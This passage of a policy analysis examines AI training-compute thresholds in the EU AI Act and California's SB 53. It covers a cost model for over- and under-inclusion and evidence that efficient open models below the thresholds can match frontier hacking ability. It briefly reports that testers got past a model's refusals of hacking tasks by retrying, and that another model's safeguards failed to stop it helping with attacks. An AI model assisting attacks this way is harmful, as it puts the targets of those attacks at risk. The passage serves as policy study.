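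The committee also cited a projection that some models in 2026 would use roughly 100 times as much training compute as models in 2023. A hundred times GPT-4's compute would be about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, but Grok 4, still the largest known training run, used about 24 times GPT-4's compute. If growth had matched the projection, more developers would probably have crossed 10^26 FLOP by now.

The final version of SB 53 has two tiers. Every frontier developer must publish a short report on each new model above 10^26 operations. Large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments. An earlier version set the revenue threshold at $100 million. The table shows how the change affects five invented companies.

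| Company | Largest model (FLOP) | Revenue with affiliates | Frontier developer | Large, at $100 million | Large, at $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 3 × 10^26 | $5 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beech | 2 × 10^26 | $300 million | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cedar | 2 × 10^26 | $20 million | Yes | No | No |
| Elm, owned by a large retailer | 2 × 10^26 | $40 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fir | 6 × 10^25 | $50 billion | No | No | No |

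Adding a revenue condition can only shorten the list. Fir has the highest revenue of the five, even when Elm's includes its owner's, but it has no duties because its models are too small. The companies that drop out of the upper tier are those like Beech and Cedar, which train very large models mostly with investors' money. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4's training run cost $490 million, so a company below the revenue threshold could hardly pay for a run of that size from its sales.

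The revenue condition probably made little difference among the developers known or suspected to have passed 10^26 by mid-2025. OpenAI and Anthropic earn far more than $500 million a year, and xAI has to include its affiliates' revenue. The condition will matter more if cheaper chips let start-ups with few customers train models at this scale.

A different amendment reduced the number of models covered without changing the number of developers. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) analysed the August version, which required large developers to publish a report on every new foundation model, a broad class of general-purpose models. The final version, from September, requires reports only on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If Claude Opus 4 was above that threshold and Claude Sonnet 4 below it, Anthropic would have had to report on both under the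 August version but only on Opus 4 under the final one.

SB 1047, which was vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million. If 10^26 FLOP cost $70 million, as Heim and Koessler optimistically estimate, the cost condition would have excluded models below about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Because computing gets cheaper every year, $100 million would have bought more FLOP over time, and the effective threshold would have risen without an amendment.

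New York and South Korea also use 10^26, so the same few developers are candidates there.

Outsiders can use what companies publish to partly check how many models California's law covers. But under the law, SB 53, developers can put the required information in a system card, a technical document that many companies released with their models before the law existed. A system card therefore doesn't prove that a model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, and counting published cards would probably overstate the number of covered models.

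### Why expectations and outcomes differ

The EU set its threshold just below the largest model of 2023, so a low estimate was right at first and became outdated as other companies caught up. The American threshold was above every known model, so any estimate above zero had to be a forecast. Such a forecast depends on the decisions of a few companies. For example, OpenAI's choice to use less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 could by itself change a count of developers with models above 10^26 from three to two.

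The rule for counting models can affect the total as much as growth does. Epoch AI counted one model per large training run because legal commentary in 2024 suggested that the EU would not treat a fine-tuned version as a separate model unless it significantly changed the risk. The AI Office's April 2025 draft would have made nearly every update to a frontier model a new model. The number of models would then have been far higher than 33, but the chairs' estimate of 5 to 15 providers would not have needed correcting.

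Regulators may know of more models than the public does, which could explain some of the difference. Companies report to the Commission in confidence and would have reported to the Commerce Department the same way, and California keeps their summaries of risks from internal use out of its public records. A regulator could therefore have an accurate count that nobody else can check. Its count could also be inaccurate, given the reluctance that Bertuzzi reported among larger providers.

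### What a miscount costs

The chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. In 2026, after news about Anthropic's Mythos model raised questions about the EU's technical capacity, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. That is about 3.3 people for each of the 12 developers on Epoch AI's list, but only about 1.2 for each of the 33 models.

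Both ratios matter because some of the work depends on the number of developers and some on the number of models. Under the safety chapter published by the European Commission, each developer writes one framework for managing risk but carries out a full risk assessment before placing each model on the market. It can reuse parts of earlier assessments that still apply. Twelve developers with 33 models would produce 12 frameworks and up to 33 assessments for the AI Office to read.

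As an illustration, if one official needed a year to examine a new model properly and the 40 safety staff could spend half their time on such work, they could examine 20 models a year. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is for 32 new models above 10^25 in 2026, so 12 would go unexamined, and by 2028 the shortfall would be 28. Under the same assumptions, 100 staff could examine 50 models a year and keep up through 2028. The forecast includes models that are not sold in the EU, but an office that planned for a handful of companies with one model each would still be badly understaffed.

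California had a different planning problem, because its estimate put the money and specialists partly in the wrong department. In August 2025 the state's Department of Justice expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year, and it could not cover the cost from its existing budget. For one to three developers, that would have been generous by European standards. But the estimate was for a version of SB 53 in which the attorney general reviewed reports of safety incidents. Lawmakers then gave that job to the Office of Emergency Services, while the Senate analysis in September repeated the Justice Department's figures.

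If a regulator expects too many companies, it wastes some money, although spare specialists can spend longer on the most capable models. If it expects too few, it has to rush its reviews or skip some, and it may use scarce experts on models that barely pass 10^25 when frontier models should have priority. Hiring more people takes time. The chairs pointed out that Britain's AI Security Institute had recruited leading researchers by approaching them directly and paying well above normal government salaries, and urged the Commission to change its hiring rules.

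They also found that following frontier developments was "nobody's job" at the AI Office, because its staff always had urgent deadlines. They proposed a small foresight unit to do it. The unit could keep a current estimate of how many models and developers were approaching the threshold, so the office would have time to hire before they crossed it.

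## Weighing over-inclusion against under-inclusion

A threshold may be worth keeping even if more models cross it than the regulator's staff can examine, provided enough of those models are dangerous and missing one would do serious harm. A simple formula can combine these considerations. The numbers must come from elsewhere, but readers can use the formula to work out what someone has to believe to prefer one threshold to another.

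### The two errors

| | Poses the risk the rule is about | Does not pose it |
|---|---|---|
| **Above the threshold** | Correctly covered | Over-inclusion: a needless inclusion |
| **At or below the threshold** | Under-inclusion: a miss | Correctly left out |

The cell a model belongs in depends on the risk the rule addresses. Larch Code, the invented programming model from earlier, might be very good at finding software flaws but weak in biology. Covering it would then be right under a rule about cyberattacks but needless under one about biological weapons.

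A single law can also leave room for dispute about which models it should cover. Hacker and colleagues defend a reading of the AI Act under which including a very capable model with near-perfect safeguards would be needless, while the Commission would consider the model correctly covered. In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) ask whether the threshold is meant to show regulators what is coming or to catch every model with a given level of capability. If the aim is to show regulators what is coming, examining a harmless model of record size is still useful, because they learn something about models of that size.

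Regulators usually cannot tell in advance which models are dangerous. Heim and Koessler point out that regulators impose requirements because a model might pose a high risk, without being sure it does. A decision to include a model may therefore have been sensible at the time, even if it later proves unnecessary.

### The loss at a given level

Call the threshold T. The loss from setting it there is:

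Loss at T = (cost per needless inclusion × harmless models above T) + (cost per miss × dangerous models at or below T)

The numbers in the following example are invented.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Harmless models | Dangerous models |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^25 | Many | 1 |
| Between 10^25 and 10^26 | 24 | 1 |
| Above 10^26 | 3 | 2 |

Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 releases the 25 models in the middle row. That saves 24 needless inclusions and adds one miss, so it pays only if one miss costs less than 24 needless inclusions. In general, raising a threshold pays if:

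cost per miss ÷ cost per needless inclusion < harmless models released ÷ dangerous models released

The full losses give the same answer. The table below counts them in units of one needless inclusion.

| Cost of one miss | Loss at 10^25 | Loss at 10^26 | Better level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37 | 23 | 10^26 |
| 24 | 51 | 51 | Neither |
| 100 | 127 | 203 | 10^25 |

Both levels produce both errors. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, comments they submitted to that group, call this outcome unfortunate but entirely plausible. But the models in the top and bottom rows don't affect the choice between the two levels, since their treatment is the same either way. A legislator comparing two levels therefore needs to study only the models between them:

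1. Name the risk, and the duty that crossing the threshold would trigger.
2. Choose two candidate levels and list the models between them.
3. Estimate how many of those models are dangerous, allowing for later improvements to them.
4. Divide the number of harmless models by the number of dangerous ones.
5. Choose the higher level only if a miss costs less than that many needless inclusions, then compare the winner with the next candidate.

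If larger models are more likely to be dangerous, this procedure gives a single best threshold. Suppose the chance that a model is dangerous is 0.1 percent at 10^24 FLOP, 1 percent at 10^25 and 10 percent at 10^26. Someone who thinks missing a dangerous model is as bad as needlessly including nine safe ones should choose 10^26. Someone who thinks it is as bad as including 99 should choose 10^25, and someone who thinks it is as bad as including 999 should choose 10^24. People who agree on every fact about the models could therefore still want thresholds that differ by a factor of 100.

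### Changing the assumptions

Errors in measuring compute can make a high threshold less attractive. Suppose one of the two dangerous models above 10^26 used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and its developer reports 9.5 × 10^25, which is within the 30 percent margin that the Commission allows. A threshold of 10^26 would now miss this model too. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would still avoid 24 needless inclusions but would add two misses instead of one, so the break-even point would fall from 24 to 12. To cover every model above 10^26 despite such errors, a legislator would have to set the threshold at about 7.7 × 10^25.

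Arnold and Bernardo expect that developers will usually know whether a law covers them, because models tend to differ in training compute by orders of magnitude. That is less true where models cluster near a threshold, as they did just above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025.

The cost of each error also depends on the duty. When a threshold misses a dangerous model, the loss is only the harm that the duty would have prevented. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a dangerous model causes $300 million of expected harm, and that notifying the regulator would prevent 1 percent of it and a full risk assessment 10 percent. Missing the model would then cost $3 million if the duty is notification and $30 million if it is a full risk assessment.

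| Duty | Cost per needless inclusion | Harm prevented per dangerous model | Ratio | Raise to 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | $50,000 | $3 million | 60 | No, because 60 is above 24 |
| Full risk assessment | $2 million | $30 million | 15 | Yes, because 15 is below 24 |

This fits Heim and Koessler's advice that stricter requirements should have higher thresholds, all else being equal. But requirements may also differ in how much harm they prevent. If the assessment prevented 20 percent of the harm, its ratio would be 30 and the lower threshold would be better.

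A law can also use both levels. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a 2024 American proposal that would have required registration and benchmark tests for smaller models, and a safety plan and a permit for larger ones. Compute is a poor basis for the most drastic decisions, because an unnecessary ban would do far more harm than unnecessary paperwork. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute should never determine whether a developer may go ahead with something risky.

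A second check can reduce the cost of a low threshold. Heim and Koessler give the example of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration and does a thorough risk assessment only if it does. In the invented example, suppose a quick test costs a tenth as much as the full duties and clears 20 of the 24 harmless models. Testing all 24 costs 2.4 units and the full duties on the remaining four cost 4, for a total of 6.4 units instead of 24. Raising the threshold is then worthwhile only if the loss from a miss is less than 6.4 units.

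The test might also clear the dangerous model. Heim and Koessler warn that evaluations may produce many false negatives because it is hard to prove that a model lacks a capability. If the test had a one in four chance of clearing the dangerous model, the break-even point would rise from 6.4 to about 8.5.

A second check on models below the threshold is a reason to set the threshold higher. The Commission can designate models below the threshold individually, so Erben and colleagues note that the threshold does not need to be perfect. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could use this power on ESM3, a protein-design model trained with 10^24 FLOP. If designation caught half of the dangerous models that the threshold missed, the break-even point in the original example would double to 48.

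### Above, at or below the frontier

Heim and Koessler describe three options, defined by where a threshold lies relative to the models trained with the most compute. The third column moves each of their 2024 ranges up by one order of magnitude, because the largest known training run, Grok 4's, has since reached about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Option | Range in 2024 (FLOP) | Equivalent range in 2026 | Reason for choosing it | Main error |
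|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the frontier | 10^26 to 10^27 | 10^27 to 10^28 | Unprecedented models may have dangers that nobody can predict | Under-inclusion |
| At the frontier | 10^25 to 10^26 | 10^26 to 10^27 | Current models may show warning signs, and governments can check developers' claims | Some of both |
| Below the frontier | 10^24 to 10^25 | 10^25 to 10^26 | A large margin of safety | Over-inclusion |

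Neither the EU's threshold nor the American threshold of 10^26, which California uses, has changed, but frontier models now use more training compute. The EU's threshold was at the frontier in 2024 and is now below it, while the American one is now at the frontier rather than above it. The EU's approach has therefore become what Heim and Koessler called very cautious, though they allowed that such an approach could be warranted if society adapts too slowly to more capable models.

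Setting a threshold above the frontier requires guessing how much compute the next generation of models will use. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after the veto of SB 1047, suggested a level between GPT-4's compute and what people then expected GPT-5 to use. GPT-5 used less compute than expected, so a threshold near the top of that range could have missed the model it was meant to catch.

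Developers can also make a model more capable after its release. To allow for such improvements, Heim and Koessler suggest a tenfold safety margin, which puts the threshold below the level at which models become dangerous with the best current methods.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that current methods can improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. A buffer of that size below 10^26 would put the threshold between 3.3 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25. But these figures describe existing methods, so they are only a rough guide to future improvements. In the EU, a buffer would also partly duplicate the counting rule, which already includes compute for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But better prompts and tools can improve a model without adding to its training compute.

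Heim and Koessler doubted that such improvements would let a model skip several generations. They may have underestimated how large a buffer was needed. Later gains from reinforcement learning were equivalent to roughly a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, which alone would have used up a tenfold buffer that counted only pre-training.

The same article suggests that open models may warrant a lower threshold for some duties, since other people can train them further and nobody can recall them. That amounts to giving them a larger buffer and treating each miss as more harmful. But in the invented example, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 to create a buffer would mean 24 needless inclusions.

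### The case for tolerating over-inclusion

The main argument for a low threshold is that missing a dangerous model can lead to permanent damage. Erben and colleagues note that harm from AI can be severe or irreversible once a model is in use. Including a model needlessly usually wastes money and time, and the developer can contest the decision. Heim and Koessler would also let companies drop precautions that later prove unnecessary.

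Over-inclusion is also easier to notice than under-inclusion. A company that faces needless duties has good reason to complain, while a risky model that falls below the threshold may go unnoticed until someone gets hurt. Regulators are therefore likely to hear more about over-inclusion, even if under-inclusion does more damage.

These are good reasons to weight misses heavily, but they do not justify an arbitrarily low threshold. There are far more small models than large ones. If lowering the threshold by another factor of ten added 500 harmless models and one dangerous one, the change would be justified only if a miss were more than 500 times as bad as a needless inclusion. Some safety advocates would accept that tradeoff and want thresholds far below 10^25. The harm from a miss is also an average over all the dangerous models that a threshold misses, including those that never cause any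 harm.

The right to contest a model's inclusion is less valuable if the process is slow, because in the EU even a successful challenge avoids only the costs that would come after the decision.

### The case against

Unnecessary duties burden small developers the most. The hypothetical $2 million assessment would add 29 percent to the $7 million that Heim and Koessler estimate for a run of 10^25 FLOP, but only 0.4 percent to the estimated $490 million for Grok 4. Transformer argues that testing every model, without a compute threshold, would ruin many start-ups and entrench the largest companies. This supports having a threshold but doesn't show that 10^26 is better than 10^25.

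To protect particular groups, such as small businesses, Arnold and Bernardo suggest excluding them or giving them lighter duties. They argue that changing the threshold is often not the best way to do this. A law could also stop covering a model that has been used for months without contributing to the risk in question, or one that people no longer use. A legislator could then keep a low threshold without imposing the full duties on every developer above it. But a small company's model may be as dangerous as a large company's, and exempting it would then leave out a model that the law should cover.

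Over-inclusion can also spread a regulator's resources across too many models. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) asks how the AI Office will allocate its scarce resources. Erben and colleagues would use compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models and recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26. They think 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. But they also say there is no clearly right threshold and that 10^25 may be reasonable, depending on the regulator's goals.

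The loss formula leaves out this problem because it assumes that covering one model does not affect the supervision of another. Suppose the regulator in the invented example can examine only ten models. With a threshold of 10^26, it examines all five models above it, including both dangerous ones. With a threshold of 10^25, it must supervise 30 models, three of them dangerous. If it picks ten at random, it can expect to examine only one dangerous model, so lowering the threshold would have made supervision worse.

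The regulator can largely avoid this by starting with the largest models. If it examined the five above 10^26 first and then five of the other 25, it could expect to reach 2.2 dangerous models. A low threshold then does slightly better than a high one. This works only if the regulator can set its own priorities, which it could not do under a law that gives every case the same deadline.

A low threshold may also create false confidence. Heim and Koessler warn that capability evaluations can seem more exhaustive than they are and lead people to underestimate the need for risk assessments. If a regulator clears dozens of harmless models, officials and the public may treat a clearance as proof of safety. A high threshold can also mislead people into thinking that every model below it is safe. In both cases, the better remedy is for the regulator to state what it tested and what it did not.

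### Where the calculation breaks down

Nobody has reliable figures for the harm done by either kind of error. There are rough estimates of paperwork costs, such as the Commerce Department's for its proposed rule, but the harm that a duty would prevent is much harder to estimate because the worst outcomes have no precedent. The formula can still show what a choice of threshold implies about these harms. A legislator who prefers 10^26 and believes that one of the 25 models it exempts is dangerous has to accept that missing that model does less harm than needlessly including the other 24, and can be asked to defend that view.

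The number of dangerous models is just as uncertain, and small changes in it greatly affect the break-even point. If two of the 25 models were dangerous, the break-even point would fall from 24 to 11.5. If none were, raising the threshold would always be the better choice. A legislator who thinks one model has a 50% chance of being dangerous and is sure the others are harmless can count it as half a dangerous model, which gives a break-even point of 49. But Erben and colleagues describe the relationship between capabilities and systemic risk as poorly understood, so such probabilities are little more than guesses. A period without serious harm would not show that none of the models were dangerous, since people with bad intentions might not have used a dangerous one.

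The most basic difficulty is that danger may not increase with compute. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, asks whether there is any point at which more compute changes a model's risk. Cohere, which develops language models, cites growing evidence in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) that more compute does not necessarily mean more risk.

A threshold can make sense even if danger rises gradually with compute. Arnold and Bernardo compare it to a speed limit of 65 miles an hour, which is useful although driving at 66 is hardly more dangerous. The formula requires only that the share of dangerous models rise as compute increases. If that share were 4 percent at every size, someone who thought a miss was more than 24 times as bad as a needless inclusion should cover every model, and someone who thought it was less than 24 times as bad should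 cover none. No compute threshold would be better than both of these options. Specialised models in biology or chemistry may come close to this case, because some could be dangerous with very little compute.

A threshold can also weaken the link between training compute and danger by changing what developers do. *Beyond Training* lists four ways to reach frontier capabilities while staying below a training-compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute at inference. If many developers did this, the models just below the threshold could be more dangerous than those just above it. A legislator who relied on models that existed before the law would then underestimate how many dangerous models the threshold misses.

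## Evidence on which dangerous models the levels miss and which harmless ones they catch

There is no agreed list of dangerous AI models, so the evidence on both errors is indirect. Researchers test models for dangerous skills such as hacking, or compare a model below a threshold with well-known models above it. The results suggest that a 10^25 FLOP threshold now misses some very capable models and still covers others that are far behind. A 10^26 threshold covers fewer outdated models but misses more of the capable ones.

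### Capable language models below 10^25

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. Its pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the short formula, a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI called it the best open pre-trained model at the time and noted that the next best, Llama 3, had used ten times as much compute. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that was built on V3 and matched OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI's speculative estimate puts o1 above the EU's threshold.

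Several later models fit the same pattern. The compute figures below cover pre-training and similar early stages.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Roughly comparable to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | o1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | 37 billion | At least 15.7 trillion | At least 3.5 × 10^24 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
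| GLM-5 (2026) | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 | Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | GPT-5.2, on reasoning |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | Slightly behind GPT-5.4, on reasoning |

The comparison for V3.2 comes from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which combines many benchmarks into one index. V3.2 scores 144.6 and the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 144.0, with an uncertainty of about three points either way. The last three comparisons come from the developers' papers, *GLM-5* (2026), by Zhipu and Tsinghua University, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). DeepSeek acknowledges that V4-Flash needed more reasoning time than V4-Pro to get similar results, and did worse on tests of knowledge and on the hardest multi-step tasks.

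Such comparisons probably make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. According to the same analysis, private tests may overstate the gap, because the people running them may use outside hosting companies that run open models badly.

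The table leaves out compute used for reinforcement learning, which the EU counts. V4-Pro would cross 10^25 FLOP with another 3 × 10^23, or 3 percent of its pre-training compute, so it is probably above the EU's threshold. GLM-5 would need another 46 percent. V4-Flash would need another 300 percent, which makes it the clearest recent example of a capable model below the threshold.

GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 are a similar case among the largest models. If Epoch AI is right that GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, a threshold between the two amounts would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed GPT-5, the more capable model. Neither model's training compute is public, so outsiders can't tell whether 10^26 falls between them.

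### Hacking tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two leading open models for hacking ability and published the results in 2026 as *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. In one experiment, the models attempted 70 tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, with five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. In another, they attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

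| Open model | Compute before reinforcement learning (FLOP) | Result on the 70 tasks | Result on the network attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Not known (GLM-5 used 6.8 × 10^24) | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

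AISI concluded that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The simulated network had no active defenders, so success there does not prove that a model could break into a well-protected company. But AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance and thinks it slightly underestimated them. V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but the testers overcame the refusals by trying again.

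GLM-5.2's training compute is uncertain. Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists it at the same size as GLM-5. If Zhipu made GLM-5.2 by training GLM-5 further, about 13 trillion additional tokens would take it past 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic has not published the training compute for the Claude models in the table. AISI's results therefore show that models near or below the EU's threshold can match the hacking ability of recent frontier models, but not how hacking ability depends on compute.

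Other testers place the open models further behind. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The two institutes later tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's code. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was well behind the leading American models, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

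A model can be months behind the frontier and still be dangerous. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3, a newer version from the same developer, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. Epoch AI placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. The model's training compute is not known, so it is unclear whether a 10^25 threshold would miss it.

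There is less evidence of actual harm. Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. Such polls would miss attacks on companies or governments that respondents never heard about.

### ESM3

ESM3 is a family of protein models from the company EvolutionaryScale. A user provides part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. This is useful for designing medicines, but it might also help someone design a toxin or a virus that evades vaccines.

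*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* divides a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. It concludes that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, building it, learning from tests and turning it into a weapon. The researchers based these judgements on ESM3's documentation, not on experiments. The researchers also cite colleagues who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk.

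The paper focuses on the smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, because anyone can download it. The paper gives this version's training compute as 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, which is almost certainly wrong. The short formula gives 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP for 771 billion training tokens, so the developer would have had to train the model on the same data 165 times to reach the paper's figure. The figure fits the largest version much better, since that version has 98 billion parameters and would reach it in fewer than three passes over the data.

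This correction strengthens the case that compute thresholds miss biological models. The largest ESM3 model took more than 10^23 FLOP to train, but EvolutionaryScale offers it only through its own service, with safety filters. The version without those filters probably took well under 10^23 FLOP, so even the old US threshold for biological models would have missed it.

Lowering the EU's threshold would not help much either. The Commission's guidelines identify general-purpose models by their ability to generate language, or images and video from text, and ESM3 generates proteins. The Commission would first have to accept that performing a wide range of tasks within biology is enough to make a model general-purpose. According to the paper, it could do so and then designate ESM3 individually, since the Act's criteria for designation mention biological sequences as a type of input and output.

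### Why less training compute can be enough

DeepSeek's models are partly the result of better algorithms and data. Epoch AI credits three techniques for V3's low compute: compressing what the model stores about earlier text, dividing work better among its experts, and training it to predict more than one token ahead. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a base model that performs about as well as V4-Pro's but uses 8 or 16 billion parameters per token instead of 49 billion, and credits part of this to better training data selection. If DeepSeek trained it on as many tokens as V4-Pro, with 16 billion active parameters, it would have used about a third as much compute.

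Distillation is another cause. A model trained on ordinary text learns only which token came next, but a student model can also learn the probability its teacher assigned to every other token. Each token therefore gives the student more information, so it needs fewer of them. As *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* points out, a model's capability then no longer depends only on its own training run. DeepSeek used a version of this method for V4, training separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then training one final model to match their predictions.

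A model distilled from another, meaning trained on its answers, may not learn everything the original can do. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so far behind on hacking. One plausible reason is that closed models usually refuse to demonstrate attacks, so a model trained on their answers would see few examples.

A model can also become more capable by using more compute at inference, which doesn't change its training compute. In *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, researchers let GPT-5.3-Codex retry hacking tasks it had failed, with up to 10 million tokens. It had been able to complete half of the tasks that take a human expert 3.1 hours, and with the larger budget it could complete half of those that take 10.5 hours.

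Longer reasoning is also getting cheaper. For a text a million tokens long, V4-Pro needs 27 percent as much compute per token as V3.2, and V4-Flash needs 10 percent. In AISI's tests, a 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro at the developers' prices.

It is less clear how much training compute longer reasoning can replace. *Beyond Training* suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP might need only 10^24 with enough inference, but offers this as an illustration, without data. More inference may also help all models by similar amounts. When AISI raised its limit to 50 million tokens per task and used a larger set of 96 tasks, the open models still matched the same closed models. Extra inference could therefore make every model more dangerous without changing how they rank.

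### How quickly a capability becomes cheaper

Estimates of algorithmic efficiency differ widely, partly because they measure different things.

- **About 3-fold a year.** Epoch AI's usual figure describes how much less compute it takes to develop a similar model from one year to the next, thanks to better training techniques and data.
- **About 6-fold a year.** Another Epoch AI estimate uses scores on many benchmarks to work out how fast the compute needed for a fixed level of general capability falls. Its range is 1- to 50-fold.
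- **16- to 60-fold a year.** The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns against building superhuman AI, estimates how fast developers can catch up with a capability that someone has already reached. They can copy published methods and learn from the leading models' answers, so this should be faster than progress at the frontier.

The table applies these rates to a capability that first needed 10^25 FLOP.

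| Yearly reduction | After one year (FLOP) | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| 16-fold | 6.3 × 10^23 | 3.9 × 10^22 | 2.4 × 10^21 |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^21 | 4.6 × 10^19 |

After three years, reaching the capability would still take more than 10^23 FLOP at the slowest of these rates and far less at the others. Within Epoch AI's own range of 1 to 50, the compute needed could be anywhere from 10^25 down to 8 × 10^19 FLOP.

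Estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls vary widely with the two models compared. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and used about a sixth as much compute, a reduction of 2.9-fold a year. The true rate was higher, because V3 was the better model. V3 also used less than a tenth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, which was only five months older, and that works out to a reduction of more than 300-fold a year. That figure is so high because Llama was inefficient to begin with, since it used all of its parameters for every token.

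The highest estimates are hard to believe for general capability. If the training compute needed for a given capability fell 16-fold a year, a model with a billion parameters and 400 billion training tokens would match one trained with 10^25 FLOP three years earlier. A model that small cannot store nearly as many facts, and DeepSeek gives V4-Flash's smaller size as the reason for its weaker knowledge. A very fast fall in the compute needed is more plausible for a narrower skill, such as solving mathematics problems.

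The same rates give an estimate of how long the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP might cover a new danger. If a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, other developers could reproduce it with less than 10^25 FLOP after about 25 months if the compute required falls 3-fold a year, 15 months if it falls 6-fold, and ten months if it falls 16-fold.

### Harmless models above the thresholds

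GPT-4 will always be above the 10^25 FLOP threshold, however outdated it becomes. The same is true of other models of its generation, such as Claude 3 Opus, at an estimated 1.6 × 10^25, and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5.0 × 10^25. These models are now far behind the best ones. GPT-6 Astra, the top model on Epoch AI's index in September 2026, scored 166, about 22 points more than the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is itself newer and stronger than GPT-4's generation. Epoch AI puts the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 at around eight points.

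An outdated model can still be dangerous, but someone planning an attack in 2026 would have little reason to use one. Llama 3.1 405B is still available to download, but so are GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, which are more capable and mostly cheaper to run. Covering Llama therefore prevents very little additional harm. Covering old models also adds little burden if their developers have already withdrawn them.

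Video generators are a less certain case. Epoch AI's list includes OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3. These models are unlikely to help anyone build a weapon or break into a computer, so a law about weapons would cover them needlessly. But a law about deception would have good reason to include them, because they can produce convincing fake footage. Even for that law, 10^25 would be a strange threshold, because it probably leaves out Kling and Seedance, which also produce very good videos.

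A much lower threshold would cover more of the models that people can misuse, but also many ordinary ones. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compares the computing power needed for harmful campaigns with that needed for legitimate work, such as training a recommendation system, detecting spam or predicting protein structures. The compute used for a single biomedical experiment could produce hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content. Limits strict enough to stop the harmful campaigns would therefore disrupt a lot of harmless work. The study covers access to computing power in general, so it is only indirect evidence about training thresholds, but the overlap it finds would be a problem for them too.

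### Hooker's critique and the replies

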